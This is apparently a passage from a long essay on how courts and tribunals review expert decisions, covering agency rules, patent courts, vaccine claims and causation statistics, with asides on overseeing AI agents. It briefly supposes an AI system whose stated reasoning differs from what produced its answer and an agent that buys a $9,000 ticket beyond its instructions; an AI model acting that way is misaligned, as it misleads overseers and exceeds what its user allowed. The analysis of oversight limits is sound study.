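Close agreement between courts and reviewers would not prove that the courts were right. The reviewers would probably have the same training as the expert witnesses and might misunderstand the agent in the same way. Courts could then make the same mistake repeatedly and still agree with the reviewers. Researchers could plant known faults in an agent's work and count how many the reviewers caught, but this would test only the kinds of fault that people already know how to create.

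## How courts review agencies' scientific predictions

When someone challenges an American federal agency's rule, judges read the agency's written explanation and ask whether it makes sense given the evidence the agency had. There is no jury, and the court normally hears no witnesses. The agency has to give its reasons when it makes the rule, whereas a surgeon can explain an operation for the first time in court and company directors rarely have to justify their decisions at all.

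### From the record to the remand

An agency usually publishes a proposed rule with its supporting evidence, invites public comments, and then issues the final rule with answers to the main objections. These documents form most of the record the court reads. Companies and campaign groups often hire scientists to write their comments, so experts have already looked for mistakes. The record closes before anyone knows how the rule will turn out, so judges have less room for hindsight than jurors do in a malpractice case.

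The court first decides what the law allows the agency to do. Bolinder (2026) insists that judges must settle this for themselves before they ask whether the agency used its authority sensibly. On that second question, the Administrative Procedure Act requires them to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". The leading explanation of those words is *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm* (1983), a Supreme Court case about car safety.

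In 1977 the Department of Transportation ordered manufacturers to fit new cars with either airbags or automatic seatbelts, which close around the passenger on their own. Its safety agency estimated that these devices could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year, and expected 60 percent of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 the manufacturers were planning automatic belts for 99 percent of cars, and owners could permanently detach most of those belts. The agency decided it could no longer expect enough benefit to justify a cost of about $1 billion, and withdrew the requirement. The insurer State Farm sued.

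Justice Byron White, writing for the Court, called this kind of review narrow and said that judges must not substitute their own judgment for the agency's. But he listed four faults that would normally make a rule arbitrary:

- The agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider.
- It entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem.
- Its explanation ran counter to the evidence before it.
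- Its decision was so implausible that neither expertise nor a difference of opinion could account for it.

Lawyers call this hard look review. The withdrawal failed because the agency had not considered an important alternative. If people were going to detach their belts, the agency could have required airbags, which it still considered effective, but "not one sentence" of its statement discussed doing so. In court, the manufacturers' side offered reasons against an airbags-only rule, such as the problem of fitting airbags in small cars, but Justice White refused to consider them. Under *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), a court may uphold an agency's decision only for the reasons the agency itself gave. This rule prevents lawyers from defending a decision years later with an analysis that nobody made at the time.

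Even this narrow test led the justices to argue about how drivers behave, and they split five to four over the belts. In surveys, drivers with automatic belts wore them more than twice as often as drivers with manual ones. But the surveyed cars would not start unless the belt was fastened, and their buyers were not typical. White left it to the agency to decide whether the surveys applied to ordinary drivers, but he faulted it for overlooking inertia. People who wore belts only sometimes might leave an automatic belt in place, because it keeps working until someone detaches it and doesn't have to be fastened for each trip like a manual one. The four dissenters thought the agency had explained itself well enough.

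The usual remedy is a remand, which sends the decision back to the agency. The agency may reach the same decision again if it gives better reasons. When the agency withdrew the rule at issue in *State Farm*, the timetable in force required large cars to comply by September 1982. After the ruling, the department brought the requirement back, and a later Department of Justice brief describes a four-year phase-in from September 1986.

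### Predictions at the frontier of science

Eighteen days before *State Farm*, the Court issued a very different opinion in *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (1983). The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had to consider nuclear waste when it licensed power plants. To avoid repeating the analysis for every plant, it adopted a single table of environmental effects. In the table, the Commission assumed that long-lived waste would release nothing once sealed in a salt bed several hundred metres underground.

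The Commission admitted that its assumption was uncertain. Water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and carry radioactive material out. Its staff modelled such a failure and found the consequences small. A federal appeals court still called the assumption arbitrary, because the boards that licensed individual plants could not take the uncertainty into account.

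The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor pointed out that the Commission was using the table only for licensing, not to choose a site or a disposal method. Elsewhere in the table, it had cautiously assumed that all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel would escape before anyone sealed the repository. The Commission was also making predictions "at the frontiers of science", where a reviewing court must generally be "at its most deferential".

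The two decisions can be reconciled because the Commission had discussed the uncertainty that its critics accused it of ignoring, while the car-safety agency had said nothing about an airbags-only rule. But scholars disagree about which case is the better guide. Adler (2021), in *Super Deference and Heightened Scrutiny*, writes that deference is arguably at its peak on scientific and highly technical matters. Gersen and Vermeule (2016), in *Thin Rationality Review*, want courts to demand less of agencies generally, since an agency short of time and information may have good reason to act before the evidence is conclusive.

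Under *Baltimore Gas*, courts give the least scrutiny to the predictions with the least evidence behind them, which are also the most likely to be wrong. This result is awkward, and the defence of it has to be that judges would make even worse predictions.

### A court that weighed the science itself

In 1973 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to reduce the lead in gasoline over five years to an average of half a gram per gallon. The Clean Air Act let the EPA regulate additives whose emissions "will endanger" public health. Nobody disputed that lead is poisonous in high concentrations or that cars produced about 90 percent of the lead in the air. But people also absorb lead from food, and some children eat old paint, so it was hard to show how much of the danger came from gasoline.

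The Ethyl Corporation and other companies sued, and a three-judge panel struck the rule down two to one. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Ethyl Corp. v. EPA* (1975), the panel required facts showing that car emissions added a measurable amount of lead to the body, and that this amount seriously threatened the health of a substantial part of the population. It held that the EPA had not met this burden. All nine judges then reheard the case and upheld the rule five to four in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976).

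The judges had to understand, for example, a dispute over whether lead in the air raised the level of lead in people's blood. The industry relied heavily on a study of seven cities that had found no significant relationship between lead in a city's air and lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. The EPA replied that people in different cities take in different amounts of lead from food, which could hide the effect of the air. It preferred to compare people within one metropolitan area, where city dwellers consistently had more lead in their blood than suburbanites. In another study, women living less than four metres from a highway averaged 23.1 micrograms of lead per 100 grams of blood, compared with about 17.5 for women living at least 38 metres away.

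Two judges in the majority, David Bazelon and Harold Leventhal, wrote separately to criticise the panel for weighing the science itself. Leventhal thought the panel had misunderstood its role in a field where knowledge was still incomplete, not that it had been too ignorant to handle the evidence. Later national surveys supported the EPA's prediction. They found that average blood lead fell by more than a third between 1976 and 1980, as refiners used less lead.

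Bazelon and Leventhal disagreed about what judges should do instead. Bazelon thought it dangerous for "technically illiterate judges" to review mathematical and scientific evidence, because judges with opposing views would each find a plausible but simplistic reason to prefer one study to another. He wanted courts to focus on procedure and make agencies expose their reasoning to other scientists and the public. In this case, he complained that the record did not clearly show when the EPA had received each piece of evidence or whether anyone had been able to comment on it.

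Leventhal saw this as giving up. He argued that courts have accepted Congress's broad grants of power to agencies because judges check how the agencies use that power. Judges needed to learn only enough science to tell whether the agency acted rationally, as they already did in patent cases. He thought no review at all was better than "a charade" in which a court approves a decision it has not understood.

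Bazelon could cite the vote as support, since four of the nine judges still thought the rule arbitrary after reading the same studies. But even with better procedure, judges have to understand the subject. To decide whether the EPA had answered the industry's point about New York and Philadelphia, a judge has to understand how diet could hide the effect of the air. Bazelon's approach would probably keep working for longer as the capability gap widened, because it relies mainly on outside scientists to find the mistakes, and they usually know more than judges. It would fail too once those scientists could no longer follow the agency's work.

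Bazelon's approach would have let courts demand extra procedures such as cross-examination, according to the D.C. Bar. The Supreme Court largely ended that approach in *Vermont Yankee* (1978), which held that courts generally may not require more procedure than the statutes do. The Court reversed an opinion Bazelon had written about an earlier version of the nuclear waste table. The decision left judges with something close to Leventhal's approach, even if they lacked the background for it.

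### Law, facts and the cases since 2024

The judges in *Ethyl* also deferred to the EPA on a question of law. The companies argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm, while the EPA read it to require only a significant risk of harm. *Chevron* (1984) made this kind of deference the general rule and required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. *Loper Bright* overruled *Chevron* in 2024.

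In *Loper Bright*, the Supreme Court considered the legal question of whether a fisheries law let the government make herring boats pay for the observers it puts on board. How many herring the boats can catch without depleting the stock is a factual question, and the Court noted that the Administrative Procedure Act still requires courts to defer to agencies on facts and policy.

A court's interpretation of a statute can decide whether a rule is upheld, however good the agency's scientific prediction was. If a court today read "will endanger" to require proof of actual harm, it would reject the EPA's lead rule without having to dispute any of the studies behind it.

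Deference on facts also has limits. One day before *Loper Bright*, in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court voted five to four to suspend a plan to reduce ozone-forming pollution that drifts across state lines. The EPA had designed the plan for 23 states, but lower courts had temporarily blocked it in about half of them. The majority thought the agency had probably failed to explain why the same limits still made sense for the rest. Justice Amy Coney Barrett wrote in dissent that the limits appeared to depend on what pollution controls cost each industry nationally, not on how many states took part. Any lawyer could ask the majority's question, but judging the answer requires some knowledge of how the EPA calculated the limits. The opinion as first published repeatedly called the pollutants nitrous oxide, a different gas, and the Court had to correct this to nitrogen oxides.

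In 2025 the Court was more deferential. In *FDA v. Wages and White Lion*, it unanimously rejected a lower court's finding that the Food and Drug Administration had unfairly changed the scientific evidence it wanted from makers of flavoured vaping products. In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, a federal board had approved an 88-mile railway in Utah after writing an environmental report of more than 3,600 pages, according to National Law Review's *Supreme Court Restores Agency Deference In NEPA Reviews* (2025). An appeals court wanted more detail on the effects of projects at either end of the line, such as drilling and refining oil. The Supreme Court reversed by eight votes to none, and five justices joined an opinion giving agencies "substantial deference" on what such a report covers and in how much detail.

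It is unclear how far this goes. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) leaves open whether the Court clarified the old standards, modified them or announced new ones. The Court's decision does weaken the remedy, because a court that finds a flaw in an agency's environmental report need not always suspend the project while the agency corrects it, as Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision* points out. The law professor Richard Pierce urges the Court to keep a strong version of the *State Farm* test in *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (2026).

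### What an explanation can reveal

A judge can catch some mistakes by comparing an agency's explanation with its record and its earlier decisions. In *State Farm*, the agency ignored the option of requiring airbags. It predicted that automatic belts would achieve little, although its own studies showed that inertia helped explain why so few people wore manual ones. It also worried that people would fear being trapped by belts they could not detach, even though it had concluded in 1978 that the release mechanism on such belts would cause no serious problem. The agency could change its mind, but it had to explain why. Sunstein (2022), in *Arbitrariness Review and Climate Change*, values hard look review partly because it makes it harder for politicians to override scientific and economic judgments.

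Judicial review is much less effective at catching a wrong prediction that is well argued than one that is badly argued. Two agencies might each put the yearly chance of a leak from a waste repository at one in 100,000, cite the same research and answer every comment, but one has left out a route by which water could get in. If no commenter knows of that route either, the two explanations will look equally good and a court will uphold both. Neither a leak nor fifty years without one would prove whether the prediction was right.

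The Commission in *Baltimore Gas* also predicted that a suitable salt site could be found, based on evidence it called "tentative but favorable". More than forty years later, the United States has no permanent repository for spent fuel from power plants. The Court was not wrong to uphold the table, given what the Commission knew, but its approval was very weak evidence that the repository would ever exist.

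Review of this kind also assumes that the stated reasons are the real ones. In 2019 the Supreme Court rejected the commerce secretary's reason for adding a citizenship question to the census, because the evidence showed that he had contrived it. Much of that evidence came from outside the ordinary record, and courts allow parties to look there only in unusual cases. (An AI system's stated reasoning raises the same doubt, since it may not be what produced the answer.)

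### Whether judges' politics affect the result

*The Real World of Arbitrariness Review* (Miles and Sunstein, 2008) found that federal judges' votes in hard look review varied considerably with the party of the president who had appointed them. The study sorted agency decisions into liberal and conservative ones and compared how judges voted on them. Democratic appointees were far more likely to strike down conservative decisions as arbitrary than liberal ones, and Republican appointees did the reverse. If judges had assessed only the quality of an agency's reasoning, the appointing president should have made little difference.

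An earlier study by Miles and Sunstein covered agencies' readings of statutes, using 253 published appeals rulings from 1990 to 2004 on decisions by the EPA and the National Labor Relations Board. The rulings included 758 votes by individual judges. *Depoliticizing Administrative Law* (Sunstein and Miles, 2009) reports that politics affects votes on both kinds of question. The pattern is strongest when all the judges on a panel are appointees of the same party, so mixed panels might reduce it.

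These results do not show which votes were wrong. Miles and Sunstein think politics plays a large enough role to justify softening hard look review, though they do not claim that it dominates. Strauss, defending *State Farm*, replies that they may be blaming the doctrine for a problem that merely shows up in the cases that apply it. Adelman and Glicksman (2020) describe the wider evidence as mixed, with most studies finding that ideology has only a modest effect. In their own data, the influence of judges' ideology depended on which party held the presidency, and they trace much of the conflict to presidents whose policies clash with the statutes.

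If which judges hear a case affects the outcome even modestly, agencies have less incentive to reason carefully, because they can answer comments more thoroughly but cannot choose their judges.

### Whether review slows agencies down

If a court may overturn a rule because the agency overlooked one serious objection, a cautious agency will spend years answering every objection or leave the old rule in place. Scholars call this ossification. *Arbitrariness Review Made Reasonable* attributes most of the burdens courts have placed on rulemaking to arbitrariness review. But Johnson notes that academics often support the claim with old studies of two agencies, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration and the Federal Trade Commission.

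Broader studies have found little sign of a general slowdown. *Administrative Procedures and Bureaucratic Performance*, by the political scientist Susan Webb Yackee and the law professor Jason Webb Yackee, examined every active federal rule-writing agency from 1983 to 2006. It found that agencies issued many rules and did so fairly quickly. Procedural constraints may even have sped them up, though this effect faded or reversed for proposals that had been pending a long time. Their 2025 paper, *Procedural constraints and regulatory ossification in the US states*, reported similar results from a survey of 1,460 state agency leaders. The closest test of the courts' own role is William Jordan's 2000 study, summarised in Jotwell. He followed 71 cases in which judges had sent rules back and concluded that this did not significantly impede the agencies in pursuing their goals.

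Pierce was not persuaded by the Yackees' article, which studied federal rules from 1950 to 1990. In his reply, *Rulemaking Ossification Is Real*, he asks what counts as slow. He points out that agencies rarely meet the deadlines Congress sets, and that a great many people who know particular agencies well consider the delays a serious problem. But missed deadlines could also mean that Congress sets unrealistic ones or gives agencies too little money.

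Jordan's cases leave out rules that agencies never proposed because they feared losing in court. Averages across all rules can also hide delays in the few that depend on disputed science. If an agency finished 299 routine rules in a year each and took ten years to finish one on a dangerous chemical, its average would be just over a year.

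## What specialized technical courts have achieved

One remedy for the technical illiteracy Judge Bazelon complained about is to use better-informed judges. Some legislatures send every dispute in a technical field to the same judges, who learn the field on the job, much as the judges of Delaware's Court of Chancery have learned corporate law. Others appoint scientists and engineers as judges. The United States mainly chose the first approach for patents, and researchers have spent decades counting how often its courts disagree about them.

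### A national court for patent appeals

A patent lets its owner stop others from making, using or selling an invention. American owners sue infringers in the ordinary federal trial courts, and until 1982 the loser appealed to the appeals court for that region. Those courts applied patent law inconsistently, so litigants had expensive disputes over where to sue. Congress responded by creating the Court of Appeals for the Federal Circuit and sending it patent appeals from the whole country. According to *Empirical Analysis of the Federal Circuit's Claim Construction Trends* (Chu, 2001), Congress wanted more certainty and less of this forum-shopping. A court can achieve both by ruling consistently, even if its rulings are correct no more often than those of the courts it replaced.

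The Federal Circuit also hears appeals about government contracts, import duties, veterans' benefits and federal jobs. The president nominates its judges as with other federal courts, and the law does not require them to have technical training. Some have had degrees in science or engineering, but a judge trained in electrical engineering still has to decide cases about proteins. Most of the trial judges whose patent rulings the court reviews are generalists who seldom hear patent cases. Semet (2019) notes in *Specialized Trial Courts in Patent Litigation* that patent cases make up less than 1 percent of the federal docket.

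Every patent ends with its claims, single sentences that define what the owner may stop others from doing. Deciding what the claims mean, known as claim construction, often settles the lawsuit. In *Markman v. Westview Instruments* (1996), the owner of a patent on a system for tracking clothes through a dry cleaner's sued a competitor whose system tracked invoices but not clothes. The patent described keeping an "inventory", so infringement depended on whether an inventory could be a list of money owed or had to include the clothes. The jury found infringement, the trial judge overruled the jury, and the Supreme Court agreed that claim construction is a job for judges. In *Cybor* (1998), the Federal Circuit confirmed that it would decide the meaning of claims on appeal without deferring to the trial judge.

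### How often the specialists reversed

Judge Randall Rader, who disagreed with that part of *Cybor*, counted 141 decisions between April 1995 and November 1997 in which the Federal Circuit had expressly reviewed a lower tribunal's reading of a claim. It had reversed at least part of the reading in 38.3 percent of them. Kimberly Moore, a law professor who later became the court's chief judge, found in 2001 and again in 2005 that, in the Federal Circuit's view, trial judges had misread claims in about a third of appealed cases. Chu examined 502 decisions from January 1998 to April 2000 and found that reversals over claim construction were less common than before 1998 but increased over the period.

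The largest of these counts, *Practice Makes Perfect* by David Schwartz (2008; not the Schwartz who wrote *Legal Error*), covers appeals from April 1996 to June 2007. The Federal Circuit rejected the trial judge's reading of 32 percent of the disputed terms and sent back 29.7 percent of cases because of a mistaken reading. One trial judge, Marsha Pechman, said of claim construction that "you might as well throw darts". The Federal Circuit reversed only 13 percent of trial court judgments overall in each year from 2004 to 2006.

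In *Phillips v. AWH* (2005), the Federal Circuit told judges to interpret patent claims mainly from the patent's own text and its history in the Patent Office, and to rely less on dictionaries. By Schwartz's count, the share of cases it sent back over claim construction fell from 41.6 percent in 2004 to 19.4 percent in 2006. Other early studies suggested that *Phillips* had changed little, but *Informal Deference* (Anderson and Menell, 2013), which followed the rulings through 2011, found a substantial drop. The paper's explanation is that the court had begun to give weight to trial judges' interpretations, although officially it still gave them none.

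In *Teva v. Sandoz* (2015), the Supreme Court then held by seven votes to two that an appeals court must accept the factual findings behind a claim construction unless they are clearly wrong, as the law firm WilmerHale explains. Teva's patent on Copaxone, a drug for multiple sclerosis, gave a range for the "molecular weight" of the active ingredient. The ingredient is a mixture of molecules of different sizes, so the figure has to be an average, but the patent didn't specify which of three methods to use to calculate it. The trial judge believed Teva's expert, who testified that a chemist would know, but the Federal Circuit rejected part of the expert's explanation. After the ruling, the Federal Circuit's specialist judges, who work from the transcript, had to apply this deference to a generalist trial judge's findings about how chemists use a term, because the trial judge had heard the experts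 testify.

The *Teva* ruling had less effect than this suggests. The Federal Circuit reconsidered Teva's patent and again found it too unclear to be valid. Later that year, Law360 (2015) reported that the court still reviewed claims afresh whenever the patent's own text settled their meaning, and that trial judges had rarely relied on experts to interpret claims. Semet found that claim construction still made a full reversal more likely in cases filed between 2011 and 2016, many of which reached the appeals court after *Teva*.

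### Disagreement is not error

A reversal rate of 32 percent shows only how often the Federal Circuit disagreed with trial judges, not how often they were wrong. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in 1953 that the Supreme Court was "infallible only because we are final", and much the same is true of the Federal Circuit in the many cases the Supreme Court never takes.

Suppose a claim has two possible readings, one of them right, and trial judges and appeals judges each choose the right one 80 percent of the time, independently of each other. In 16 percent of cases the trial judge is right and the appeals court is wrong, and in another 16 percent the trial judge is wrong and the appeals court is right. The appeals court therefore reverses 32 percent of readings, although it is no more accurate than the trial judges, and half of its reversals replace a right reading with a wrong one. If trial judges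 were right 90 percent of the time, the reversal rate would fall only to 26 percent. The rate could also fall because trial judges had learned to copy the appeals court's mistakes.

Some patent claims may have no single correct interpretation. Judges have to read them as a hypothetical ordinary practitioner in the field would have, and Schwartz quotes a trial judge who often sees "a couple of reasonable interpretations". Krause and Auyang (2014), in *What Reversals and Close Cases Reveal About Claim Construction*, by contrast, attribute most reversals to trial judges' failure to follow the Federal Circuit's principles. But they also found that the Federal Circuit's own judges differed widely in close cases, which makes those decisions hard to learn from.

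The reversal rate also depends on which cases people appeal and how researchers count them. For example, Rader left out cases the court had affirmed without an opinion, which made reversals look more common. *Empirical Analyses of Judicial Opinions* (2016) is mostly about how such choices can produce different results for the same court.

### Whether practice makes better judges

To test whether trial judges improve after the Federal Circuit reviews their work, Schwartz grouped the appeals by how many claim construction appeals the trial judge had already had.

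| Judge's earlier appeals | Cases | Sent back for a claim construction error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 453 | 29.6% |
| One | 197 | 27.4% |
| Two | 106 | 30.2% |
| Three | 56 | 28.6% |
| Four | 30 | 50.0% |
| Five or more | 72 | 27.8% |

Chance could easily produce differences of this size, including the jump at four, which rests on 30 cases. Judges did no better after their first reversal, and those who had handled more than 150 patent lawsuits did about as well as those who had handled ten or fewer. In a later study, Schwartz (2009) found no clear advantage for the International Trade Commission, whose judges regularly hear patent disputes over imports.

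These results are weaker evidence than they look that trial judges don't learn from experience. In the two-reading example, a considerable improvement by trial judges lowered the reversal rate by only six points, and a drop that small among 72 cases could be chance. Experienced judges may also be better at getting people to settle the easy cases, leaving mostly hard ones for the appeals court. And judges have little reason to work at a reading that will get no deference. The data do more or less rule out that experience brings trial judges close to agreement with the specialists on the appeals court.

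In 2011 Congress set up a ten-year pilot program in 14 trial courts to give some judges more experience with patent cases. Judges who did not want a patent case could pass it to colleagues who had volunteered for more of them. The reporter Ryan Davis quotes Representative Lamar Smith's argument for the idea: "Practice makes perfect, or at least better." According to the legal news service MLex, pilot cases were more likely to settle, reached trial 15 percent faster on average and led to fewer appeals. However, the Federal Circuit reversed them about as often as other cases. The program ended in 2021.

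Pilot judges volunteered, and patent owners can often choose where to sue, so the two groups of judges may have had different cases. Semet tried to correct for this in a sample of 434 appeals by controlling for the technology, the legal issue and the length of the case file, and by matching similar cases. She still found no effect on reversals. But trial judges who had previously sat on the Federal Circuit as visitors were 11 percent less likely to be fully reversed. This could have happened even if the visitors didn't understand the technology any better. They may have learned how the court's judges think, the court may invite trial judges whose work it already likes, or its judges may be reluctant to overrule a former colleague.

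### The Supreme Court and the specialists

The Supreme Court's nine generalists have often overruled the Federal Circuit. In the term that ended in June 2014, they heard six of its patent cases and affirmed only one, and all six rulings were unanimous. That is a poor record, although the Supreme Court reverses most of the decisions it reviews from any court.

The reasons for the Supreme Court's reversals of the Federal Circuit are more informative than their number. In *eBay v. MercExchange* (2006), the Supreme Court rejected the Federal Circuit's practice of almost automatically ordering infringers to stop, because judges in other fields weigh the circumstances first. In *KSR v. Teleflex* (2007), the patent covered an adjustable car pedal combined with an electronic sensor, both of which already existed. Under the Federal Circuit's test, a combination usually counted as obvious only if something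 specific would have led an engineer to make it. The Supreme Court thought the Federal Circuit had applied this test too rigidly and credited engineers with too little common sense. In both cases, the justices objected to rules that had developed in one field without much comparison with the rest of the law, and they didn't need to know more engineering than the specialists to do so.

### For and against a single court

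The best argument for a single patent court is that a patent covers the whole country. If one appeals court held a drug patent valid and another held a similar one invalid, companies would again race to file in the friendlier court. The judges of a single court also don't have to relearn patent law for every case, and they are more likely to recognize a weak argument because they have probably heard it before.

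*Rethinking Patent Law's Uniformity Principle* (2007), by Craig Nard and John Duffy, criticized having a single court hear patent appeals. It argued that a single court misses the benefits of several courts considering the same question, because those courts can criticize each other and a bad rule in one region is easier to notice when other regions get better results. Nard and Duffy proposed letting at least one other appeals court hear patent cases, which would allow some competition without bringing back a dozen versions of the law.

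Dissents by Federal Circuit judges and review by the Supreme Court, which defenders can point to, are not quite as good as having a second court. A dissent does not show how the alternative rule would have worked, and the Supreme Court takes few patent cases. But a second court would bring back some forum-shopping, and businesses would wait longer to find out which rule applies to them. It is hard to say how much uniformity they would lose, because scholars dispute whether the outcome of an appeal already depends on which Federal Circuit judges hear it. Chu found no sign that it did.

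Another objection is that a specialized court may come to favour the people who use it most or care most about who sits on it, a problem known as capture. Congress set up a Commerce Court in 1910 to review railroad regulation and abolished it three years later, partly because it seemed to side with the railroads. Critics have similarly accused the Federal Circuit of favouring patent owners. The risk is probably smaller in patent law, where large companies are often on both sides. Drug makers usually want strong patents, while many software and electronics companies spend more time defending themselves against other people's patents. Experience with patent cases also doesn't seem to make trial judges favour patent owners. Mark Lemley and colleagues, in *Does familiarity breed contempt among judges deciding patent cases?* (2014), found that judges with more patent experience ruled for patent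 owners less often.

### Putting scientists on the bench

Germany went further than the United States by making scientists and engineers full judges of its Federal Patent Court, founded in 1961. When someone asks the court to cancel a patent, three technical judges and two lawyers usually decide the case, so a chemist on the panel can explain the chemistry to the lawyers in private and vote on the result. Infringement suits go to ordinary courts, whose judges are lawyers, and lawyers also hear appeals from the Federal Patent Court's rulings on validity. One court may therefore read a claim narrowly to save the patent while another reads the same claim broadly to find infringement.

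The Unified Patent Court, which opened in June 2023 for most EU countries, can decide both infringement and validity in one case. It keeps a pool of technical judges sorted by field and assigns one whose field matches the dispute, so an electrical engineer does not have to judge a case about proteins. Many of these judges work part-time and otherwise practise as patent attorneys. This keeps their knowledge current, but their firms may have clients with an interest in how the law develops, so the court needs strict rules on conflicts of interest.

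The US Patent and Trademark Office has long reconsidered granted patents when someone shows it earlier patents or publications that cast doubt on them. In 2012 it began using a trial-like procedure called inter partes review, in which a challenger argues that the invention was not new or was obvious. Three administrative judges decide, and the law requires them to have legal knowledge and scientific ability. They must normally finish within a year of opening the review. Semet suggests that the future may lie with this kind of review rather than with more specialized trial courts, which may lack the resources and technical knowledge to make good patent policy. However, the judges belong to an agency that answers to the president, and in October 2025 the agency's director took over deciding which reviews to open.

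The Patent Office's technical judges are hard to compare with juries because the two apply different standards of proof. A challenger in court needs clear and convincing evidence that a patent is invalid, but at the Patent Office the challenger only has to show that invalidity is more likely than not. The office may therefore cancel a patent that a jury has upheld without either of them having made a mistake. Every comparison between technical and ordinary judges is difficult, because nobody has an independent list of which patents were really valid. A court of chemists can look more competent than a court of lawyers, but nobody can measure by how much.

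### The vaccine program

In 1986, when lawsuits were driving vaccine manufacturers out of the market, Congress created a compensation program for vaccine injuries, financed by a tax on each dose. People who believe a covered vaccine harmed them file a claim against the government and do not have to prove that anyone was careless. Special masters at the Court of Federal Claims, who are lawyers hearing vaccine cases full-time, decide the claims.

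Much of the expertise that special masters rely on is in a table of vaccines, injuries and time limits. If a patient goes into anaphylactic shock within four hours of a tetanus shot, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. Health officials draw on medical research to decide what belongs in the table, so the special master does not need to settle the science again in every case. Claimants whose injury is not in the table, or began too late, must prove causation with expert evidence.

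The hardest test for the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program was a group of more than 5,000 claims that vaccines had caused autism. The special masters heard a few test cases at length and rejected all of them in 2009 and 2010, in agreement with large studies. They had great sympathy for the families, and an ordinary jury might have found it harder to reject the claims. But the masters could rely on those studies, which covered huge numbers of children and which no court could have produced by itself.

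Special masters are supposed to decide within 240 days, but contested claims often take years. The simple procedure was designed for claims covered by the Vaccine Injury Table. After officials narrowed the table in 1995, most claims fell outside it and became disputes between experts. The health secretary can change the table by regulation, so its quality also depends on the officials who maintain it.

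### A court for AI agents

Hyperdimensional's *A Legal Framework for AI Agents* proposes a new court or arbitration system for disputes about AI agents. It would apply the existing law on people who act for others and adapt it case by case. Users would ordinarily be responsible for what their agents do, unless an agent went wildly beyond its instructions. Those instructions would consist of the user's prompts, the developer's directions to the model and the user agreement. The losing side could appeal to the ordinary courts. The essay leaves the forum's design for later, including who would sit on it. The arbitration company JAMS has offered special rules for AI disputes since 2024, but they apply only if both sides agree to them.

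Such a tribunal could probably do parts of the job well. Suppose an agent told to book a flight buys a $9,000 ticket, and nobody had set a budget. To decide who pays, the judge has to compare the instructions with what the agent did. That is closer to the dispute over the dry cleaner's "inventory" than to chemistry. After a few hundred such cases, the tribunal would have consistent answers, and most people would settle without a hearing. Its judges would also know what an agent's logs normally contain, so they would notice sooner if something was missing.

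Judging the quality of the agent's decision is harder. A polymer chemist on the bench could help with Teva's patent because chemists had written it for other chemists to use. If an agent designs a polymer by a method that no chemist can follow, the chemist on the bench can judge it little better than the lawyer next to her. She may even do harm if she mistakes an unfamiliar step for an error and the lawyers defer to her. Appointing more chemists would not help. Practice alone would not help either, because judges learn from their mistakes only if somebody can point them out.

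The tribunal might still learn something from the number of complaints without understanding any of the trades. If it received 40 complaints about one company's trading agent and ten about a rival's that had made as many trades, it could ask the first company to explain the difference. This would work only if the companies disclosed how many trades their agents make, and if enough of the people who lost money noticed and complained. Very few patients injured by medical negligence ever complain, even though patients can at least feel that something is wrong.

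## Proving causation when the mechanism of harm is opaque

A court that finds a defendant careless must still decide whether the carelessness caused the harm. Under the usual test, called but-for causation, the court considers whether the harm would have happened anyway if the defendant had taken proper care. In *Barnett v. Chelsea and Kensington Hospital* (1969), a casualty doctor in London refused to see a night watchman who was vomiting, and the man died of arsenic poisoning hours later. The judge found the doctor negligent, but the widow lost her claim because treatment would probably not have saved her husband.

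When claimants blame a drug or chemical, American courts usually split causation into two questions. General causation is whether the substance can cause this kind of harm, and specific causation is whether it harmed this claimant. People rarely dispute general causation after a car crash, because they understand how a crash can break a leg. But a birth defect may look the same whether or not a drug caused it, so parents have to rely on statistics about other children.

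### From relative risk to one person's illness

The relative risk, RR, is the risk of a disease among people exposed to something divided by the risk among people who were not. Suppose that 20 in every 100,000 people develop a disease each year, but 30 in every 100,000 who take a certain drug do. The relative risk is 1.5. Of those 30 patients, 20 would presumably have fallen ill anyway, and the drug accounts for the other 10. If nothing distinguishes the patients from each other, the chance that the drug caused any one patient's illness is 10 in 30, or 33 percent. In general,

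probability of causation = (RR − 1) / RR.

If a drug triples the risk of an illness (a relative risk of 3), then of every 60 patients who took it and became ill, 40 are ill because of the drug, so the probability that it caused a given patient's illness is 67 percent. At a relative risk of exactly 2, the probability is 50 percent. A civil claimant has to show that causation is more likely than not, so courts often look for a relative risk above 2. A federal appeals court required this in 1995 in *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a suit over birth defects. The Texas Supreme Court also relied on the doubling of risk in *Havner* (1997), but declined to make it a conclusive test.

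The threshold can make a manufacturer pay much less or much more than the harm it caused. Suppose each patient's loss is $1 million. At a relative risk of 1.5, all 30 patients lose in court, and the manufacturer pays nothing for the $10 million of harm it caused. At a relative risk of 3, all 60 win, and it pays $60 million for $40 million of harm.

A relative risk is also an average, which may not fit the person in court. Suppose the drug adds 10 cases per 100,000 people regardless of their other risks. If a claimant has no family history of the disease and a background risk of 5 per 100,000, the relative risk is 3 and the probability of causation is 67 percent. If another claimant's background risk is 40 per 100,000, the relative risk is 1.25 and the probability is 20 percent. A court that applied the average relative risk of 1.5 to both would wrongly reject the first claim.

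The formula also assumes that the drug causes illness only in people who would otherwise have stayed well. The epidemiologist Sander Greenland has objected that an exposure may bring forward a disease that someone would have developed years later. The drug harmed such a patient, but she doesn't appear among the extra cases, so the formula can understate the probability of causation. The relative risk may also be wrong, because the study was small or because people who took the drug differed from the others in some other way that affected their risk.

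### Bendectin and breast implants

Tens of millions of pregnant women took Bendectin for morning sickness. About 3 percent of babies have a birth defect, so among every million women who took the drug, some 30,000 would have had an affected child even if it were harmless. Around 2,000 families sued the manufacturer, Merrell Dow. The company offered $120 million to settle in 1984, but an appeals court rejected the way the trial judge had grouped the claims. An Ohio jury then found for the company in a trial covering hundreds of claims. Other juries found for the families, and one in Washington, D.C., awarded a single family $95 million in 1987, but the courts later threw out the award.

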